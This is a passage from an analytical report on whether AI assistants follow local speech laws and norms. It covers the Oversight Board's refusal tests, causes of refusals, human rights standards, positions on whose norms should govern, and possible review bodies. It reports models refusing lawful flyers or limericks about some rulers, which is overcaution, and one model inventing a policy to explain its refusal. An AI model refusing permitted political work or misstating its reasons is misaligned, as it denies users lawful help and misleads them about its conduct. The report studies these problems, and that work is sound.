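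These averages give more weight to the models that answered most often. Most of the difference on protest came from Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models. Both DeepSeek models advised against protest whenever they answered about a Chinese target, and all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's responses to the three opinion questions favoured the Chinese authorities. These results look more like bias towards the authorities than caution about the user's safety.

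### Why a model might refuse

The Oversight Board ruled out some causes by writing the system prompt itself, turning off the cloud services' filters and sending each request without any earlier conversation. That leaves mainly the training data and post-training, although a company could still have put something behind the interface that outsiders can't see. The DeepSeek and Llama models ran on Google's cloud service, not DeepSeek's or Meta's, so any restriction in those most likely came from the models themselves.

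Social media companies can hide a post in just the country whose law forbids it, but a restriction trained into a model applies wherever the model is used. A company in Brisbane that uses the model to help customers write leaflets may not know the restriction is there.

#### Caution about danger to the user

Post-training teaches models to avoid helping people get hurt, and someone who hands out a flyer attacking the Thai king could go to prison. This explanation fits the frequent mentions of risk and the greater reluctance to help with flyers than with limericks.

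The wording of the flyer request makes it even more plausible that the models refused out of caution about the user. The prompt read "There is a protest in {jurisdiction}", followed by the request for a flyer. A model asked about Thailand would naturally assume the flyer was for use in Thailand. The requests came from an Australian network address, but nothing in the prompt mentioned Australia. The Board's example is demonstrators in Brisbane who want to speak out against events in China, but no prompt described a protest like that. A better test would have been to ask for a flyer to hand out at a protest outside the Thai embassy in Canberra. If the refusals disappeared, caution about the user would be their likely cause.

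The limerick request didn't place anyone in the country, so danger to the user is a weaker explanation for refusing it. But the headline figures of 14 and 34 per cent combine flyer and limerick requests. Concern that the user might be arrested also doesn't explain the results for Taiwan.

#### Training data

A model may have learned from its training text to associate criticism of certain rulers with arrests, bans and warnings, and it could also have absorbed a government's own account of itself. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study in Nature which found that government-shaped text in languages other than English can affect American models trained on it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one, but when they asked in Chinese, it replied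 that this depends on the definition of democracy. They found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the chatbots.

That finding doesn't easily apply to the Board's results. The Board asked everything in English, and apart from DeepSeek's answers about China, the models did not generally favour restrictive governments. A model that had absorbed a regime's propaganda would presumably recommend supporting the regime, but most models recommended support less often for restrictive governments than for permissive ones. The first possibility, that a model has learned to associate a subject with trouble, fits better. In practice, that association would be hard to distinguish from caution acquired in post-training.

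#### Deliberate rules

A company may also have told its model to avoid criticising certain governments. This is most plausible for DeepSeek, since Chinese rules require providers of AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. The Board found no evidence of such a rule at the American companies, and the pattern of refusals makes a simple list of protected rulers less likely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey and wrote the fifth, whereas a strict list would normally give the same result each time. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, thinks many of the effects could come from inadequate checking by the companies rather than deliberate censorship (Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*).

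The Oversight Board reached no conclusion about the cause. It suspects that weaker and less consistent differences come from associations in the training data, and that more consistent ones come from post-training. Of the three explanations, caution about danger probably fits the most results from the American models, but no one has tested it directly.

### Why the model's own explanation doesn't settle it

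Some refusals mentioned the law. When asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not produce content that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws", which are laws against insulting a monarch. This reply is weak evidence that Google trained the model to obey Thai law everywhere. A model produces its explanation like any other text, by writing what plausibly comes next, and usually has no reliable access to what caused its refusal. Thailand's lèse-majesté law is famous, so a refusal to criticise the king is likely to mention it whatever the cause.

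The Oversight Board's tests contradicted Claude Sonnet 4's explanation for refusing to write a flyer against Erdoğan. The model responded that it could not target specific world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote flyers against President Trump and King Charles in all five attempts for each. It refused all five attempts for each of the Thai king, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia and President Xi. A user who had asked only about Erdoğan would have had no reason to doubt the stated policy.

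Better-designed tests can narrow down the possible causes. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate refusals of harmful requests from refusals of political subjects. They replaced each politically sensitive request with one that only asked whether the model could answer questions on the topics involved. Because the new request contained nothing harmful, they counted a refusal as censorship, and they found censorship in most of the seven models they tested. Adding this control to the Board's study would have shown whether a model avoids the Thai monarchy altogether or only flyers against it, but not whether anyone had intended the result.

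Repeating a test over time gives another kind of clue. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes *AI Watchman*, a project that asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion. At about the same time, Texas legislators passed a bill that let people sue anyone who distributes the drugs by post. If the two were connected, one American state's law would have changed what the model would repeat to users everywhere, and the problem would not be confined to authoritarian governments. But the timing is the only evidence of a connection, and Dai and colleagues offer it as a lead for further investigation.

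To establish the cause, an investigator would need internal company material, such as its post-training guidelines, any government requests it had received, and versions of the model from before and after post-training.

### Whether newer models do the same

The ten jurisdictions differ in many ways besides their speech laws, such as how much English text exists about their leaders. To address part of this problem, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 political requests about lawful, non-violent activities such as petitions, strikes and opinion pieces. Each request had three versions, set in China, a democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the place names and the name of the government.

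The four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) refused 22.9 per cent of the requests set in China, none of those set in democracies and 0.3 per cent of those set in invented places. Nearly all the refusals were of requests to organise other people. The American models refused about 45 per cent of the requests to organise political activity in China, a figure calculated from the published rates. They were more likely to refuse when the activity opposed the government. Requests to organise a book drive or a tree-planting day did not raise the refusal rate in the same way, so the models weren't refusing simply because a request involved a gathering.

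Four Chinese models went much further, refusing 86 per cent of the requests set in China and 24 per cent of those set in democracies. Kimi, one of the four, gave detailed help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city but refused the same help for Chinese cities.

These results show that the name of the country can cause a refusal on its own, and that three newer American models and an older one share this tendency as a group. They are weaker evidence that assistants apply a country's restrictions to users elsewhere. Every request began "I am an ordinary citizen" and then named the cities where the activity would take place, so it read as if it came from someone living there. Someone in Wuhan who organises a strike against government policy may be in danger, and the refusals could reflect that. China is also the only restrictive state in the comparison. Liu and colleagues say they cannot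 tell from their design when in development the pattern arose, or whether regulation caused it.

When the experiment was repeated in Chinese with the Chinese models, the gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set in democracies was about 18 percentage points, down from 62 in English. The gap shrank partly because the models more often gave hedged or partial answers instead of refusing. Counting those answers as failures to help raised the Chinese-language gap to about 32 points. The Board's English-only results are therefore weak evidence of what someone writing in Thai, Arabic or Turkish would get.

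### How far the Board's results reach

The Oversight Board tested models through a bare interface rather than the apps most people use, so the gap may be wider or narrower in those apps. The Board also told the models to follow the user exactly, which was meant to encourage compliance, so they might refuse more often without that instruction.

The Board also deliberately chose jurisdictions at opposite extremes. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classes all five restrictive places as "not free" and all five permissive ones as "free". The results therefore don't cover the many countries in between, and the average would probably change with a different ten countries. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since March 2026, so the percentages apply to the versions tested and not to what a user would get today.

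Tang reports that the Associated Press emailed several of the companies about the findings and got no immediate reply. Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, welcomed the report and said free-speech advocates should take it seriously, but noted that the cause remains unresolved. Meta funds the Board, and the test included one of Meta's models, so readers may wonder about a conflict of interest. The Board says that Meta had no role in the research and that the Board commissioned a review from Duco Advisors, an outside consultancy.

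### What the Board asked companies to do

The Oversight Board considers laws against criticising the authorities incompatible with international human rights law, and its recommendations follow from that. It wants AI companies to:

- disclose government requests that affect what a model produces, at any stage from training to use, and explain how they responded
- publish a policy on government demands that conflict with human rights law
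- tell users when a legal restriction, company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal or changed an answer, and name the country and the restriction
- look for restrictive speech rules that a model has picked up unintentionally, and remove them
- describe these risks to the businesses and governments that build on the model

The notice to users would work well for a filter or a written rule, because the company knows about the rule and can attach a message to it. It would not work for behaviour that the model learned in training without anyone intending it. The company wouldn't know which refusals to label, and if it left the explanation to the model, users could get more invented policies like the one about world leaders. The company would first have to find such behaviour by testing, for example by sending the same request with different countries' names in it. This test takes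 little enough effort to run on every new version.

The Oversight Board has no formal way to influence the policies of the companies whose models it tested, and only Meta had publicly shown interest in working with it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

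## Whose norms should an assistant follow when they conflict?

The Oversight Board judged AI models by international human rights law. A Saudi official could object that Saudi Arabia never joined the treaty that contains that law's main rules on speech. A user in Riyadh could object that neither the Board nor the official should decide what she reads.

People who argue about whose norms an assistant should follow usually treat one of five things as the final authority: human rights, the nation, the user, the user's community, or a single global standard. In many cases the choice makes no difference. For example, an assistant shouldn't recommend a clock as a gift for a grandmother in Taipei under any of the five. The choice matters when one person wants the assistant to depart from a norm or law and someone else has a reason to object.

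### A floor of human rights

Thoughtful people hold different moral views, and evidence and argument won't lead them all to agree. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that even if a developer built the true morality into a model, they would be imposing it on everyone who remained unpersuaded. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles that people with different moralities could all accept.

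Gabriel takes one answer from the political philosopher John Rawls. In an "overlapping consensus", people agree on a principle for different reasons. One person may support a right to protection from violence because life is sacred, another because the state owes it to citizens under a kind of contract, and a third because it makes people better off. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising candidate for such a consensus, since they have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. They could serve as a rights floor, a minimum that every local adaptation must meet. Above the floor, an assistant could adapt as much as local people liked. OpenAI also sets limits that no localised version may cross, but it chose those limits itself and can change them.

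Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that such a shared core exists. They follow the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that each person's morality is "thick", or full of local detail, from the start, rather than a thin universal morality with local customs added. People feel a breach of its most local parts as strongly as a breach of the parts that other cultures share. Any morality that pleased everyone would have to be very thin. On this view, a rights floor either settles very little or presents one culture's morality as everyone's.

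A defender can answer that a floor is supposed to be thin. Walzer's point is a strong objection to giving an assistant one complete morality, but a much weaker one to a short list of things it must never help anyone do. Gabriel concedes, however, that rights not to be harmed give little guidance despite their wide support, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. He also warns that agreement may be partly verbal. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles found that they converged on words such as "fairness" but differed over what the words required, and that Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in writing them. The consensus is probably strongest on violence and weakest on insult and blasphemy, where governments and assistants are most likely to clash.

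#### The Article 19 test

For speech, the floor takes a fairly exact form. Under Article 19.3 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression only by law, and only where this is necessary for one of a short list of purposes. Lawyers turn this into three questions:

1. **Legality.** Does a law set out the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids? The state has to show the legal basis.
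2. **Legitimate aim.** Does the restriction protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals? No other purpose counts.
3. **Necessity and proportionality.** Does the restriction meet a real threat, and does it limit speech no more than it has to?

A restriction must pass all three. The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, interpreted the test in General Comment 34. Coliver expected the comment to matter most in Asia and the Middle East, which lack regional human rights courts (Coliver, in *Article 19*). The Covenant also requires states to ban incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, and those bans must pass the same test, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

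Suppose a government wants assistants to stop discussing homosexuality with anyone in the country. If an official just telephones the company, the restriction fails the legality requirement because it has no basis in law. If parliament passes a clear law, the government can cite public morals as its aim, but it cannot rely on one religion's teaching alone. According to Nugraha (2021), in *From ‘Margin of Discretion’ to the Principles of Universality and Non-Discrimination*, the Committee has held that public morals must derive from many traditions. The government would then have to show what harm the conversations do and why a narrower rule, such as an age limit on sexual content, would not prevent it. A ban that also stops a nineteen-year-old from asking about HIV would be very hard to defend.

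The test applies only to restrictions on expression. It doesn't cover whether an assistant should use a Korean director's first name, and a company that relied on the test alone would have no guidance on most everyday norms.

#### What Principle 23 asks of a company

The Covenant binds states, and only those that have joined it. China has signed it without ratifying it, and Saudi Arabia has done neither. The nearest equivalent for companies is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which are not legally binding. Principle 23, whose text appears in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, asks companies to do three things:

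- obey all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights, wherever they operate
- "seek ways to honour the principles" of those rights when requirements conflict
- treat the risk of causing or contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance

Under the official commentary, local conditions may change the risks a company faces, but its responsibility stays the same everywhere. A company therefore can't excuse a harmful restriction by saying it is normal locally.

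Principle 23 is not a blanket instruction to break local law. The BIICL, a legal research institute in London, says that when a law conflicts with human rights, a company can comply in a different way, challenge the law in court, delay, practise "responsible non-compliance", or leave the country. For example, an AI company ordered to suppress criticism of a ruler might filter it only inside that country and tell users about the law, but the company would still be helping to enforce a bad law.

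#### Why companies can't borrow the courts' margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights often gives governments some latitude, called a margin of appreciation, when it decides whether a restriction was necessary. It reasons that national authorities know their own society better than judges in Strasbourg do. It tends to allow more latitude on morals and religion, where European countries differ, than on political speech. A company might similarly want to defer to each government on sensitive subjects.

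In General Comment 34, the UN Human Rights Committee refuses to use a margin of appreciation to decide how far freedom of expression extends, and requires the state to show the precise threat in each case. The title of Nugraha's article describes a similar move in the Committee's decisions on public morals, away from a "margin of discretion" for states. A company that has promised to follow UN standards therefore can't rely on such a margin.

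The doctrine would suit companies badly in any case. A court defers to a government that knows the country and, at least in principle, answers to its voters and judges. It also defers only after national courts have had a chance to examine the restriction. A company that deferred to a ministry's letter would do so before anyone had examined the restriction. It would also have a commercial reason to defer most to the governments of its largest markets. Etiquette requires no margin, because addressing someone by surname doesn't restrict anyone's rights.

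Meta's Oversight Board already applies rules written for states to a private company. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* defends this practice but takes seriously the concern that a private body may lack the legitimacy to make public rules when societies weigh the value and harm of speech differently.

### National self-determination

The case for national self-determination starts from the fact that voters can replace their government but not the management of OpenAI. It is strongest in public institutions. An assistant in a state school does part of a teacher's job, and countries already decide what their textbooks cover and which languages their teachers use. A country that has argued for decades over how to teach its civil war has good reason not to let a company in San Francisco decide how to teach it.

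Gabriel sees the appeal of having an AI follow principles of justice that the society around it endorses, because outsiders then aren't imposing their values on anyone. He notes that Rawls extended this reasoning to non-liberal societies that have their own internal consensus.

National decisions can also protect people when a company has failed to. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's Grok, and the Philippines announced a ban, because people were using it to make sexualised images of women and children without consent. Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* notes that regulators in all three countries justified the bans on grounds of safety and rights, not religious morality, and acted before many Western governments.

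The main difficulty is that a government is distinct from the people it governs. Gabriel argues that only a "naive form of cultural relativism" would let whoever happens to govern a territory decide how people there may use AI. He adds that some practices are oppressive even when most people support them, so a popular vote would not always settle the matter either.

Defenders of self-determination can accept much of this and keep their position by giving more weight to a rule that an elected parliament passed after open debate, and that courts can strike down, than to a decree. Leibo and colleagues observe that norms about what is proper to say can suppress discussion that would reveal how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. Laws against criticising rulers punish such discussion, and so remove the evidence that the people chose those laws. Defenders of self-determination therefore have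 reason to give them less weight than, for example, a rule about the language of instruction.

Where people use the assistant also matters. A ministry that buys an assistant for its own offices is setting terms as an employer and a customer, but it needs a much better justification to dictate what an adult citizen may ask on her own phone.

### The user's own choice

Advocates of user choice say an assistant should follow the user's norms because the user has to live with the result. If a young woman wants to write a letter breaking off an arranged engagement, for example, she will have to live with the marriage if she doesn't send it, not her neighbours or the company that runs the assistant. A television channel has to pick one programme for everybody, but an assistant can give each person a different answer, so there is less need for a village or a country to agree on one.

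Gabriel gives three reasons not to treat preferences as decisive. People sometimes want things that harm them. They also have preferences about how other people should live, and some want to hurt others. Finally, people adapt to hardship. The economist Amartya Sen observed that someone with few opportunities may learn to want very little. A wife who asks how to stop annoying a husband who controls her money may have adapted in this way, and an assistant that simply helps could make her situation worse.

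These objections apply most strongly to a machine that infers people's wishes from their behaviour, which was Gabriel's main target. An explicit request is better evidence of what someone wants. The assistant can also tell the wife about other options while still helping her, and it can refuse to help her husband track her phone, because that would harm someone else. User choice still offers little guidance when the user hasn't expressed a preference, which is common, or when the assistant is writing to a third person with their own expectations.

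#### When a preference conflicts with a norm

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested what models do when a user's preference conflicts with a local norm. Each case in their test, PACT, describes a social situation in a particular country, a norm that applies there, and a personal preference that goes against it. In one case, people in Ethiopia share a stew from a common dish, but one diner prefers a separate portion. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

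The researchers took the norms from NormAd and a second collection covering 149 countries, and had GPT-4o write the preferences. They then varied the age, sex and home country of the two people involved, and which of them wanted to ignore the norm. This produced 318,720 items, which they gave to five small open models and GPT-5.4-mini.

The choice of model made the largest difference. In the larger of the test's two parts, Llama allowed the preference 34.2 per cent of the time and Mistral 0.8 per cent. Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.354 for the model and 0.121 for the country whose norm was at stake. On average, country shifted the models' behaviour by 7.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for age and 0.7 per cent for gender. A user's freedom to depart from a norm may therefore depend more on which model she uses than on where she lives. Post-training made Llama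 more willing to allow preferences and Mistral less willing, so developers are influencing the balance between user and culture, perhaps without intending to.

The models also gave locals less freedom than visitors, allowing the preference 12.2 per cent of the time when both people came from the same country and up to 16.7 per cent when the person choosing came from elsewhere. A Saudi woman who wants to ignore a Saudi custom may therefore get slightly less support than a tourist would. The models were especially unlikely to allow preferences in Saudi Arabia, Afghanistan and Bangladesh, but this is harder to interpret because the norms tested differed between countries and some may have been more serious than others.

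Borah and colleagues also put 63 of the scenarios to 200 people in five countries. Participants said what they would do and what most people would consider appropriate. The table shows how often they chose the personal preference over the norm.

| Participants' country | What they would do | What most people would find appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |
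| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |

People in all five countries followed the norm more often than not. Americans, whom researchers usually class as highly individualistic, were the least likely to put their own preference first. When the models answered the same questions about what they would do, GPT-5.4-mini chose the preference 13.6 per cent of the time, less often than people in any of the five countries. OLMo chose it 64.8 per cent of the time.

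Participants disagreed with one another most about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people know when their own norms are negotiable and see foreign ones as simpler. The survey's design may have contributed, because the instructions told participants which option followed the local expectation, and someone who knows nothing about Ethiopian meals might well defer to it. The models' own variation was a poor guide to which cases divided people. Its highest correlation with human disagreement, for GPT-5.4-mini, was only 0.24.

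The study can't show what an assistant ought to do. It forced a choice between two options, when a real guest might eat a little from the shared dish and explain. Some models were also sensitive to the order of the options. In one check, OLMo followed the norm 88 per cent of the time when that option came second and 42 per cent when it came first. The researchers randomised the order in the main test, which should balance out this effect, but the sensitivity suggests that some of the models did not consistently favour either option. The human results are more useful here. If people disagree most about their own country's norms, an assistant that enforces a single norm on a local user will often be siding with some of her neighbours against others.

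### Communities within a country

Many people hold their norms as members of a group smaller than a country, such as a congregation, a language group or a profession. A minority's norms may lose every national vote. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, explain why counting preferences fails to protect such groups. Everyone may value the right to speak their own language, but if only a minority risks losing it, the majority may not recognise the threat.

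Leibo and colleagues propose many assistants instead of one, each of which a community of users can adapt. They expect a single standard for every context to produce a "lowest common denominator" that pleases nobody. They would divide authority among users, communities, companies and governments, an arrangement that the political economist Elinor Ostrom called polycentric governance. They don't expect these groups to agree. They think societies hold together despite deep disagreement because they have ways of settling conflicts, and that an AI system should help people live with disagreement instead of searching for values they all share.

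But communities have majorities and dissenters too. If a strict religious community adapts an assistant so that it won't discuss leaving the faith, members who are thinking of leaving suffer most. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that what a community considers appropriate may be harmful, and give the example of slavery, which people once accepted.

One answer is that members of a community can use a different assistant. Leibo and colleagues imagine a phone with two apps that run on the same model, one for technical support and one for writing comedy. Someone who opens the comedy app accepts its looser norms and has little reason to complain about a joke. This works for an adult who can choose, but not for a sixteen-year-old whose parents or school installed the only assistant she can use. A community's version is therefore easier to defend when members choose it than when others assign it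 to them.

#### Who may speak for a culture

Any position that gives weight to local norms needs someone to identify them. Companies have begun to consult the public, but often narrowly. Anthropic recruited 1,000 people, all in the United States, to help write rules for Claude. Carozza and Nossel (2025) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations* that OpenAI's products are available in more than 150 countries, but when it set up a council on mental health, every member except one Briton was based in North America.

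Inviting more people would help, but Cohen and Suzor doubt it would be enough. The company still chooses the participants and the questions, and can ignore the answers. A discussion that aims at consensus can also hide who was left out. They argue that outsiders must be able to challenge decisions afterwards, which requires groups that can organise, a separation of powers within the governance system, and information that doesn't come from the company.

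By the same reasoning, a person's claim to speak for a culture deserves more weight if they can name the people they represent and if others in the community have had a safe opportunity to disagree. The weight also depends on the subject. A ministry can state what the law requires, and clergy can explain what their tradition teaches, but neither can establish on its own authority what young people in the capital think of couples who live together. Borah and colleagues found the most disagreement among people judging their own country, so a spokesperson who reports that everyone agrees has probably left out some people's views.

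### One standard for everyone

People who ask an assistant the same question arguably deserve the same answer, whatever their nationality. A single global standard treats them alike, and it may also help a company resist pressure from governments. A company that refuses to suppress criticism of any ruler can give every government the same reply, but if it makes an exception for one, others will ask why they don't get one too.

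Gabriel makes a technical argument, comparing AI with the internet, whose common protocols still shape how it works everywhere despite many governments' efforts to localise it. Carozza and Nossel, who both sit on the Oversight Board, want companies to combine consistency across borders with local political and cultural knowledge. They consider the Board's use of human rights law a universal approach that would work equally well for language models.

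A global standard has to be based on some set of norms, however, and a company's existing default, which is usually closest to the model's own idea of American norms, is a poor candidate. Leibo and colleagues compare the usual voice of today's assistants to that of a corporate customer service representative. Governments also have more to gain from influencing a single standard. It may be harder to change, but if one government succeeds in restricting it, the restriction applies to users everywhere.

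Supporters of a global standard can reply that it need not be the current default. Rawls proposed that people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks people in this position would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want it to remain under human control and benefit the worst off. They would be unlikely to choose one etiquette for the world, since each would risk having to follow someone else's. A sensible global standard would therefore apply the same rules everywhere but let the answers vary. For example, the rule "Address strangers as people there expect" produces different greetings in Berlin and New York.

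In this form, a global standard looks much like a rights floor, but the two differ over local law. Some countries ban publishing opinion polls in the last days before an election. Such a ban can pass the Article 19 test, so a rights floor would let an assistant withhold poll results from users in those countries. A strict global standard would require the assistant to give the results to everyone or to no one.

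### Where the positions part

The table applies each position to three cases. Supporters of the same position could disagree about some of the answers.

| Position | A rude limerick about the king, requested in Bangkok | A letter breaking off an arranged engagement | A state school's assistant that teaches only the official history of a civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights floor | Write it, or comply with the ban as narrowly as possible | Write it | Allow, if pupils can find other accounts elsewhere |
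| National self-determination | Refuse, if the law has real public support | Write it, if the law permits | Allow |
| User choice | Write it and mention the legal risk | Write it | Let pupils ask for other accounts |
| Community pluralism | Write it, to protect dissent | Write it, though a community's own version might decline | Include minorities' accounts |
| One global standard | Do the same as in London | Write it | Give the same account as everywhere else |

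The engagement letter causes the least disagreement. Most positions let a norm shape the advice, for example by prompting the assistant to suggest a gentler way to tell the parents, but don't let it override a lawful request. Only a community's own version of the assistant might refuse, and the woman could then use another assistant if she was free to.

The limerick divides them more deeply, because it raises the question of whether a law deserves obedience just because it is the law. Under a rights floor, somebody has to decide whether the law passes the Article 19 test. In practice that will often be the company, although the test was designed for states and the bodies that supervise them. People who distrust governments more than companies may accept this, but anyone who thinks it is worse for a foreign company to overrule a parliament must accept that assistants will enforce some unjust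 laws. More evidence about local norms can't resolve that disagreement, though an independent review of the law before the company acts would narrow it.

The school case depends on how much authority an institution has over the people who rely on it. A ministry has a strong claim to set the curriculum, but a pupil from the side that lost the war also has a claim to learn that other accounts of it exist. The more easily she can find those accounts outside school, the less the positions differ.

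Evidence about local norms is most useful when the user has expressed no preference and no law applies, so the assistant needs a default. If nine in ten people in a place share a norm and the rest don't much mind it, following it is reasonable on almost any view. If people there are evenly split, following the norm means taking a side, and the assistant would do better to offer both options or ask the user.

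## What kind of body could review an assistant's fit with local norms?

No standing body appears to hear cases about whether an assistant fits the norms of the people who use it. Suppose an employee in Seoul notices that her assistant keeps addressing directors by their first names. She can press a thumbs-down button, write to the developer or switch to another product, but she can't get a reasoned decision from anyone outside the developer.

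Outside scrutiny of AI companies in general has wide support. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters published between July and October 2026 and finds that all of them treated independent oversight as essential. But their priorities differed, and few people signed more than one. Employees of AI companies wrote about the race between developers, while two groups of researchers and evaluators wrote about testing models. Only one letter, with 84 signatories, came mainly from the "global majority", roughly the people of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Pielemeier's organisation, the Global Network Initiative, helps lead the project behind that letter.

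Five kinds of body could plausibly do at least part of this review: the Oversight Board, a company's own ethics board, outside evaluators who work inside a company, a national communications regulator and the EU's scientific panel on AI.

| Body | Members | Funding | What it can see | What it can order | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, on Meta's platforms | 20 outside experts | Meta, through a trust | Whatever Meta discloses | Removal or return of a post | Users and Meta |
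| Oversight Board, on other companies' models | The same | The same | What any customer can see | Nothing | Nobody |
| Company ethics board | Usually people the company picks | The company | Potentially everything | Whatever the company has agreed to | Usually only the company |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff of outside testing organisations | Varies | Internal systems, by agreement | Nothing | Nobody |
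| National communications regulator | Officials | The state, or fees from companies | Whatever the law lets it demand | Changes, fines or a block, if the law allows | Varies by country |
| EU scientific panel | Experts picked by the European Commission | The EU | Information the Commission obtains | Nothing | No members of the public |

### The Oversight Board

Facebook (now Meta) announced the Oversight Board in 2018, when it was in trouble over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which involved users' personal data, and over hate speech that had contributed to violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Facebook's decisions about posts outside the United States were also failing to take account of local languages, culture and politics, according to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

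#### Members

The Board had 20 members in July 2026. Its bylaws require members to come from seven regions and limit each to nine years of service (Oversight Board, 2025). Facebook chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the other early members, but members now vote on new ones. Under the charter, the trustees can dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content (Oversight Board, 2023).

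Twenty people can't know the customs of every country, and one of the seven regions, Asia Pacific and Oceania, stretches from Japan to Tonga. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) records that people consulted before the launch called it "practically impossible" for a board to represent all users. They wanted members who would serve every user instead of speaking for a constituency. The same approach makes sense for cultural cases. A Nigerian member would probably know more than her colleagues about Nigerian weddings, but perhaps not about weddings among the Tiv or the Kanuri. Other people would have to supply the evidence for her to judge.

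A founding member of the Board wants it to have more members from outside North America and Europe, fewer lawyers and more ordinary users (*AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, Just Security).

#### How a case reaches a decision

Users can appeal to the Board when Meta has removed their post or left up someone else's. Meta can also refer cases and ask for policy advice. A committee of Board members picks the cases by majority vote, and the full Board can overrule it. Lawfare explains that the committee favours cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. The Board asks Meta questions, holds roundtables with civil society groups and invites public comments, of which it has received more than 11,000.

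In *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer who sits on the Board, describes how members reach a decision in two steps. They ask whether Meta followed its own rules, and then whether those rules comply with international human rights law. A review body could take the same steps with an assistant, starting with the company's published guidelines, such as OpenAI's default on following relevant social norms. Human rights law gives little guidance on everyday norms, so for most of them the company's guidelines may be the only standard available.

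The Board has published a little over 200 decisions in response to millions of requests, and a decision can take months, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. It can decide urgent cases within 30 days. Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation from inside Facebook, thinks critics make too much of the small number. Many appeals concern plain errors that the company readily corrects once someone points them out.

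The small number of people affected could matter more in cultural cases, because the selection criteria favour problems that affect many people. A complaint about a language with 40,000 speakers would compete with complaints from tens of millions of people. Delay also matters more, because developers release new models often.

#### What Meta has to do

The Board's ruling on whether a post stays up is binding. According to Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), the company also agreed to apply a ruling to copies of the same content if the Board asks and if doing so is technically and operationally feasible. The Board can recommend changes to Meta's rules and automated systems but can't require them. Meta must respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days.

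"Binding" here means Meta has promised to comply. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* objects that the Board has no formal legal authority and exists "at the whim of its creator". So far Meta has kept its promise, even when doing so was risky. Yoshino recalls that the Board ordered the removal of a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents. Board members feared he would throw Facebook out of the country. Meta disagreed with the ruling but took the video down.

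The Board counts 75 per cent of its more than 300 recommendations to Meta as implemented. This includes some that Meta adopted only in part, as Yoshino and Lemos (2026) note in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. The figure also leaves out decisions that Meta never put to the Board. In 2025, for example, Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its hate speech rules without consulting the Board. A coalition that includes human rights and fact-checking groups then urged the Board's members to resign together (Engadget, *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*).

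Yoshino still thinks the recommendations have done more than the rulings, because rulings often correct obvious mistakes while recommendations deal with their causes. Two of the Board's interventions concerned what words mean locally:

- Protesters in Iran used a phrase that can translate as "death to Khamenei" to mean "down with Khamenei". After the Board objected to treating it as a threat, Meta allowed it in the context of the protests. Instagram posts containing the phrase rose by 29 per cent across the same pages, groups and accounts.
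- The Arabic word *shaheed*, loosely "martyr", had led to more removals than any other single word. Meta treated it as praise whenever it appeared near the name of someone the company considered dangerous. After Meta adopted most of the Board's proposals, daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5 per cent.

News events may explain part of either rise. Even so, outsiders persuaded a global company to change rules that led it to misread local speech, and a reviewer of assistants would be trying to do something similar.

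#### Who pays

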